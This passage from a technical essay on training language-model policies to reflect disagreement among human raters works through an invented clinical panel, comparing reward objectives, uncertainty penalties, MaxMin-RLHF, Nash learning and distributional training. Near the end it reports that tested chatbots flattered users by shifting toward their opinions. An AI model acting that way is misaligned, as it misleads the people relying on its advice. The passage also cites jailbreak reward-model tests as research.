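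These are substantial improvements, but the remaining errors are large. A policy that always chose the response with the higher reward would have a divergence of 0.36 on a 7-to-3 pair, and at most 0.69 on any pair. The repaired Llama policy was therefore further from the reward model than such a policy would be, and the OPT policy was only just below the 0.69 maximum. Part of the error may come from comparing the probabilities of two specific texts, which depend heavily on length. The policies could match the reward model better in what they recommend, but the experiment didn't measure that.

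*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies methods that use pairwise preferences directly instead of a single reward, including those whose policies give only responses in the Smith set. This is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it by majority vote. If the set contains several responses, the policy has to mix them. In the earlier example, the majorities form a cycle, so all three answers belong to the set. But if there are only two answers and A beats B by 7 votes to 3, the set contains only A, and such a policy would never give B.

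### Variety without the vote share

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a repair that aims instead to make every good response equally likely. The developer chooses a reward threshold for good responses, and the method adjusts the rewards of all responses above it to cancel the starting policy's preferences among them. This would protect answer B if it scored above the threshold, but the optimal policy would then give A and B equally often whether the vote was 6 to 4 or 9 to 1.

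The next table shows how often the optimal policy gives A for the clinical pair under each formula, with $\beta = 0.1$ in formulas whose penalty uses $\beta$.

| Objective | 7-to-3 vote, even start | 7-to-3 vote, start at 20% A | 5-to-5 vote, start at 20% A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 99.98% | 99.9% | 20% |
| Reversed KL penalty | 94% | 91% | 20% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 98.6% | 97% | 33% |
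| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 1$ | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| Preference matching | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Equal probability for good responses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rows that come close to 70% do so only because the reward margin is correct. If a reward model trained on majority labels had pushed the margin to 3, preference matching would produce a policy that gives A 95% of the time. HH-RLHF records one winner per pair, so Xiao and colleagues matched their policies to a reward model trained without vote shares.

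## Policy objectives that make use of the spread

Soft Preference Learning and preference matching still train the policy on one score per response. They therefore treat two interchangeable answers the same way as two answers that each seriously worry half the panel. Other objectives use the spread of scores that a distributional reward model or a reward ensemble has learned. Some lower the reward for answers that divide people, some protect the group that the policy serves worst, and some try to reproduce the disagreement in the policy's outputs.

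The same invented panel can serve as a test case for all of these objectives. Seven of ten specialists favour starting the drug (answer A) and three favour repeating the test (answer B). Answer C is now a vague statement that the choice depends on the patient. The specialists rate each answer from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Ratings from the seven | Ratings from the three | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
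| A, start the drug | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.83 |
| B, repeat the test | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 1.37 |
| C, vague | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

A beats both of the others by 7 votes to 3, and C is nobody's first choice.

### Lowering the reward of contested answers

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, giving a reward of $\mu - \lambda\sigma$. Another option is to use a lower quantile of the predicted distribution as the reward. For a normal distribution the two are nearly the same, since the 1% quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

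Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from a worst-case argument. Suppose an opponent can replace a response's reward distribution $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but has to pay $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

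The opponent's best choice is $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which gives more weight than $p$ does to low scores. Substituting $Q^*$ into the total cancels the terms in $r$ and leaves the formula on the right.

For answer A, the effective reward is 3.62 when $\beta = 10$, 2.16 when $\beta = 1$ and 1.12 when $\beta = 0.1$. It approaches the mean of 3.8 as $\beta$ grows and the lowest rating, 1, as $\beta$ shrinks. Hahami and colleagues use this dependence on $\beta$ to connect three older rules for reward ensembles, which take the average score, the minimum score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

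The variance rule comes from assuming a bell curve. If $r$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, completing the square in the exponent gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

In the earlier Gaussian example, answer A had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, its effective reward is $1 - 4/0.2 = -19$. Answer B, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, gets −1.25. The reward model predicts that 69% of specialists prefer A, yet a policy trained on these rewards would almost never give it. A has the higher effective reward only if $\beta$ is above 1.875, far higher than the values developers normally use.

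The penalty also depends on the arbitrary scale of a Gaussian reward model. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the predicted votes unchanged but changes A's effective reward from −19 to −1,990, because the variance grows a hundredfold. A lower quantile, or a mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, is simply multiplied by ten, so the ranking of the answers stays the same.

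A reward of −19 lies ten standard deviations below A's mean, where the bell curve has almost no probability. Hahami and colleagues warn that at small $\beta$, the Gaussian formula can fall below every score in an ensemble, which is lower than any distribution over those scores could give. They still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few models give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, which would move A's effective reward by 14 points in the example. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the policy's $\beta$ to set the penalty, but they note that a developer could set the two separately.

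### Does the penalty help?

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested lower quantiles on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response. For pairs of one safe and one harmful response, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. The models had trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, some of them from GPT-3.5. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, which is how often a model agreed with human raters about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

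| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, ordinary scoring | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ordinary scoring | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |

The distributional models did worse than the standard one until the team switched to a lower quantile, so the gain comes from penalizing spread. In one example, a user asked for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The Gaussian model gave the harmful response a higher mean than the refusal because the harmful response was more helpful, but it also gave it a higher variance, so its lower quantile fell below the refusal's.

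The team tested scoring on ready-made pairs and did not train a policy. Training pushes a policy toward responses that score well, which might include harmful ones to which the reward model wrongly assigns a narrow distribution.

Fang and colleagues come closer to that test. In the experiments with MultiPref reward models described earlier, they also varied the quantile. When the reward model only picked the best of several responses, lower quantiles led to picks that a stronger reward model scored higher on average. In PPO training, the policies trained with the hard-label and plain Gaussian models quickly deteriorated, while those trained with the anchor-label models stayed stable. But Fang and colleagues compared quantiles only on selection, so their results do not show that a lower quantile protects a policy during training.

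The gains with Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model are much smaller. Ranking candidates by $\mu - 0.4\sigma$ instead of the mean improved accuracy in all nine settings they report, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. In the largest test, with 32 candidates per prompt, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 57.80%.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) penalizes uncertain rewards during policy training. It stores the reward distributions of recent responses, uses them to estimate how uncertain each new response's reward is, and subtracts a penalty based on that estimate. This is meant to keep the policy producing responses that the reward model can score with little uncertainty.

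### Abstaining

A developer can also let the reward model decline to choose. Wang and colleagues draw reward samples for the top two candidates and estimate how often the runner-up would beat the winner. For a simple pair, they estimate the probability $p$ that the first response scores higher and define the uncertainty as

$$U = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain.

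Dropping the most uncertain 30% of cases raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points on five tasks with checkable answers. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the gains ranged from 4.6 to 7.3 points, with the largest on helpfulness pairs, where accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. These gains are useful, but an ordinary reward model could also abstain when its margin is small. Without a comparison to that baseline, it is hard to say how much the full distribution adds.

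In a clinical system, abstaining could mean passing the case to a person, which at least prevents the policy from hiding a dispute. But the uncertainty score is a rough guide to which cases need this. It is 1 for both the dangerous and the harmless 5-to-5 splits. For the strict and lenient graders, it would be 0.5 even though both prefer A, because the samples for the two answers are independent.

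### Penalties favour vague answers

The next table applies several penalties to the panel of ten. The last two rows use $\beta = 0.1$.

| Reward | A, start the drug | B, repeat the test | C, vague | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | A |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 3.07 | 2.35 | 3.0 | A |
| Mean minus 1 standard deviation | 1.97 | 1.53 | 3.0 | C |
| 10% quantile | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |
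| Effective reward, exact | 1.12 | 2.04 | 3.0 | C |
| Effective reward, Gaussian formula | −13.0 | −6.6 | 3.0 | C |

Under every penalty except the mildest, the policy chooses the vague answer, which loses to A by 7 votes to 3. The policy learns to avoid saying anything that specialists dispute, so these objectives use the spread but do not preserve it. They discard both the majority's view and the minority's, whereas ordinary training would have discarded only the minority's.

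This may be acceptable when dissent is a sign of danger. In the jailbreak test, the contested responses were harmful and the safe alternative was a refusal. If the three specialists rate A at 1 because they have noticed a drug interaction, a vague answer is better than a confident recommendation to start the drug. But the penalty would be the same if they rated A at 1 only because they preferred to wait.

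The penalty could also favour a better answer than C. If a candidate explained both options clearly and all ten specialists rated it 3.5, the mean would still select A, but a penalty could select the explanation. A penalty favours the highest-rated uncontested answer, so the result depends on whether the policy ever writes a good one.

These methods come from work on model error, which is part of the problem. Hahami and colleagues state that the variance helps only if it tracks the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Penalizing that uncertainty makes sense because a high score on unfamiliar inputs may be a mistake, and the penalty shrinks as the data improve. A penalty on disagreement among specialists would not shrink with better data, so it would treat a settled difference of opinion as a permanent fault in the reward model.

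### Protecting the camp that the policy serves worst

MaxMin-RLHF starts with a separate reward model for each group of judges. Chakraborty and colleagues then train one policy to maximize the average reward of whichever group gets the least from it, following an egalitarian principle from social choice theory. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) writes the objective, with its KL penalty, as

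$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$.

Suppose the seven and the three are stable camps and there is no KL penalty. If the policy gives A with probability $a$ and B otherwise, the larger camp's average rating is $2 + 3a$ and the smaller camp's is $5 - 4a$. The lower of the two averages is highest when they are equal, at $a = 3/7$. The policy then recommends the drug 43% of the time and another test 57%, and both camps' average rating is 3.29. Adding C would not help, since both camps rate it only 3.

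Compared with always giving A, this policy raises the smaller camp's average from 1 to 3.29 and lowers the larger camp's from 5 to 3.29. The average over all ten specialists falls from 3.8 to 3.29. The policy gives both recommendations, but it gives the minority's more often than the majority's.

The calculation does not use the sizes of the camps, so a camp of one specialist in a hundred would have the same influence as a camp of three in ten. This protects a lone expert equally whether that expert knows something the others have missed or is wrong.

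MaxMin-RLHF also requires different groups' scores to be on a common scale, which comparisons alone can't provide. Adding a constant to all of one camp's scores changes none of its predicted votes, so a Bradley–Terry model does not determine that constant. But if the smaller camp's scores were all four points lower, that camp would always be the worse off, and the policy would recommend another test every time. The common scale has to come from another source, such as ratings with agreed meanings.

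How much the majority loses depends on whether one response can satisfy everyone. In the movie-review experiment described earlier, one review could be both positive and concise, but a recommendation to start a drug now can't also be a recommendation to wait. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine policies using less computation, adds two practical objections to MaxMin-RLHF. Balancing competing objectives can make training unstable, and training several reward models as well as running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation.

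### One policy per reward model

The most direct way to reproduce a split is to train several policies. Halpern and colleagues propose fine-tuning one policy for each reward model in a pairwise calibrated ensemble. The system can then sample a policy according to the ensemble's weights and return its answer.

For the clinical panel, one reward model would represent the seven specialists with weight 0.7, and another would represent the three with weight 0.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first policy almost always gives A and the second almost always gives B. Each policy has collapsed onto a single answer, but the weights preserve the split, so over many requests the system gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

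A single policy can also produce this result here. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic version of their effective reward, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of contested answers instead of lowering it. For this panel, starting from equal probabilities for the three answers and with $\beta = 0.1$, it leads to a policy that gives A 70% of the time, B 30% of the time and C almost never. They do not propose it for this purpose, and a small change in the ratings can break the match. If the three specialists had rated B at 4.5 instead of 5, the policy would give B only 0.3% of the time. Separate policies avoid this problem because each depends only on how its own reward model scores the answers.

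But good calibration on pairs does not guarantee that the sampled answers match what people would choose. In the earlier three-answer example, the specialists' first choices were 40% A, 30% B and 30% C. The best two-model ensemble ranked the answers A, B, C with weight 0.6 and C, B, A with weight 0.4, so its policies would give A 60% of the time, C 40% and B never.

Perfectly calibrated reward models also don't guarantee that the policies' answers reflect the panel's preferences. In the earlier panel, half the specialists rank the answers B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. An ensemble with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A matches the panel's vote share on every pair of answers, but its policies would give A half the time, although no specialist ranks A first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration could instead apply to the policies' output probabilities. They chose to apply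 it to the reward models because that is easier to work with, and their experiments measure the reward models' votes and rankings.

Sampling is also an odd way to give medical advice, because it makes a patient's treatment depend on chance. Halpern and colleagues see sampling as especially valuable for creative work such as story writing. They describe two other ways to use the policies. The system can collect an answer from each policy and either show them all or merge them into one consensus statement, which they recommend for open-ended advice. It can also choose the policy that best fits a user's stated preference.

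### Nash learning

Nash learning does without a single reward. It trains the policy on a model of pairwise preferences, and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself.

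*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates the appeal of the Nash policy with three types of people, each preferring a different answer. If the types are equally common, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a policy that maximizes a learned reward gives one answer every time, while the Nash policy stays close to an even mixture.

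The mixture depends on a cycle of majorities. In the three-answer example, A beats B by 70% to 30%, B beats C by 70% to 30%, and C beats A by 60% to 40%. The Nash policy gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, so no opponent can win more than half the comparisons against it. These proportions follow from the sizes of the majorities and need not match the shares of specialists who rank A, B and C first (40%, 30% and 30%).

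When one answer beats each of the others, the Nash policy again always gives that answer, even if it wins a vote by only 51 to 49. A small shift in support can therefore change the policy abruptly. If support for C over A fell from 60% to just above 50%, the policy would give A and C about half the time each. If support fell just below 50%, the policy would always give A.

Adding a KL penalty softens this. With an even start and a penalty strength of 0.1, the Nash policy gives A 88% of the time after a 7-to-3 vote, compared with 99.98% under the standard objective. The share is lower because the Nash objective scores responses by their probability of winning, and A's is only 0.2 higher than B's, whereas the reward margin was 0.85. The policy still exaggerates the majority, giving A 98% of the time after a 9-to-1 vote.

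A better argument for Nash learning is that it limits how badly the policy can serve people on average. In their survey of social choice, Halpern and colleagues compare its worst-case loss of average utility with that of the Borda winner. When people choose very consistently, the best available average utility is at most about $\eta/2$ times the Nash policy's, where $\eta$ measures consistency. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\eta$. No rule that uses only anonymous pairwise votes can guarantee a better ratio than Nash learning, apart from terms that become negligible as $\eta$ grows. The guarantee also holds with a KL penalty, relative to other policies that stay equally close to the starting model.

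Nash learning is also robust to two common defects in the data. Without a KL penalty, its solution for a single prompt is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, which exact copies of an answer do not distort, although near-copies can. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the solution is still a maximal lottery when people who have no preference pick an answer at random. Neither property helps the three specialists who wanted another test, because the majority's answer still wins.

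### Training on the distribution of answers

A developer who wants a model to reproduce a distribution of human answers can train it on that distribution directly. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The method applies the soft-label loss to the model's own answers, using the share of people who chose each option as the target, so training does not push the model towards the majority's answer.

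Jo numbered the answer options and measured the results by Wasserstein distance. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on new questions. Choosing one temperature for the whole dataset reduced it only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the human answers in advance. Training on one topic, such as politics, improved the match with human answers on nearly all the others.

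Open-ended answers were much harder to match. Jo also trained on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, for which 100 people had each given a short answer. On new questions, the model misplaced an average of 67% of the probability, 7 points less than before training. For about 20% of new questions, none of the model's answers matched any human one. A treatment recommendation is longer and harder to classify than a *Family Feud* answer, so matching a distribution of clinical advice would probably be harder still.

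Training on the surveys also had a side effect: it lowered the model's score in almost all of the 15 subjects sampled from a general-knowledge test. Training on *Family Feud* raised scores on the same test but damaged the model's creative writing. The model cut off about a third of its short stories and wrote jokes without punchlines. These effects might be smaller in a larger model. The people in both datasets were members of the public, so the experiments do not show whether the method works for experts, whose panels are far smaller.

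*SHALA-LLM* (2026) instead trains the model to write the distribution in its response. For tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the model writes a probability for each possible label. Reinforcement learning then rewards the response for matching the distribution of labels that people gave.

A policy can avoid the collapse described in the previous section if it responds with a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. Suppose the reward is highest when these probabilities equal the vote shares. After a 7-to-3 vote, the best response is "70% A, 30% B". Even if strong optimization makes the policy give only that response, the response still includes the minority's share of the vote.

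The method needs a fixed list of labels and a record of how people voted on them. For clinical advice, a developer would first have to sort free-text recommendations into a few options. The model's output would also have to include the reasons specialists choose each option, since a clinician can learn little from a percentage alone about which one suits a particular patient.

### What one user sees

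A policy that samples in proportion to the votes still shows a clinician only one recommendation per query. With a 70–30 split, a clinician who asked twice would see both options 42% of the time, and one who asked five times would see both 83% of the time. Few people ask the same question five times, and those who did might conclude that the system was unreliable rather than that specialists disagree.

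*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that this is a general weakness of measuring diversity across a whole set of responses. Chatbots trained on human feedback also tend to agree with the user. If a chatbot tells clinicians who lean towards the drug to start it, and those who lean towards waiting to wait, its answers could match the split among clinicians while each clinician hears only their own opinion. Letting users choose a policy that fits their stated preferences has the same drawback.

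They therefore want the disagreement to be visible in the conversation. The system should say that its view is one of several, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only when given a reason. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on questions about contested values, both models often shifted towards the user's opinion and seldom gave a principled reason. Both models are now old, and the questions were not clinical.

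Only a few of the objectives in this section can show an individual clinician that specialists are divided. A system with several policies can present all their answers together. Merging the answers into a consensus statement is riskier, because the statement that everyone can most easily accept may be as vague as answer C. A model trained to report vote shares can describe the division in one sentence, but the shares have to be accurate. Current reward models often fail to recognise which pairs divide a panel, and a clinician who reads that 70% of specialists would start the drug has no easy way to check the figure.
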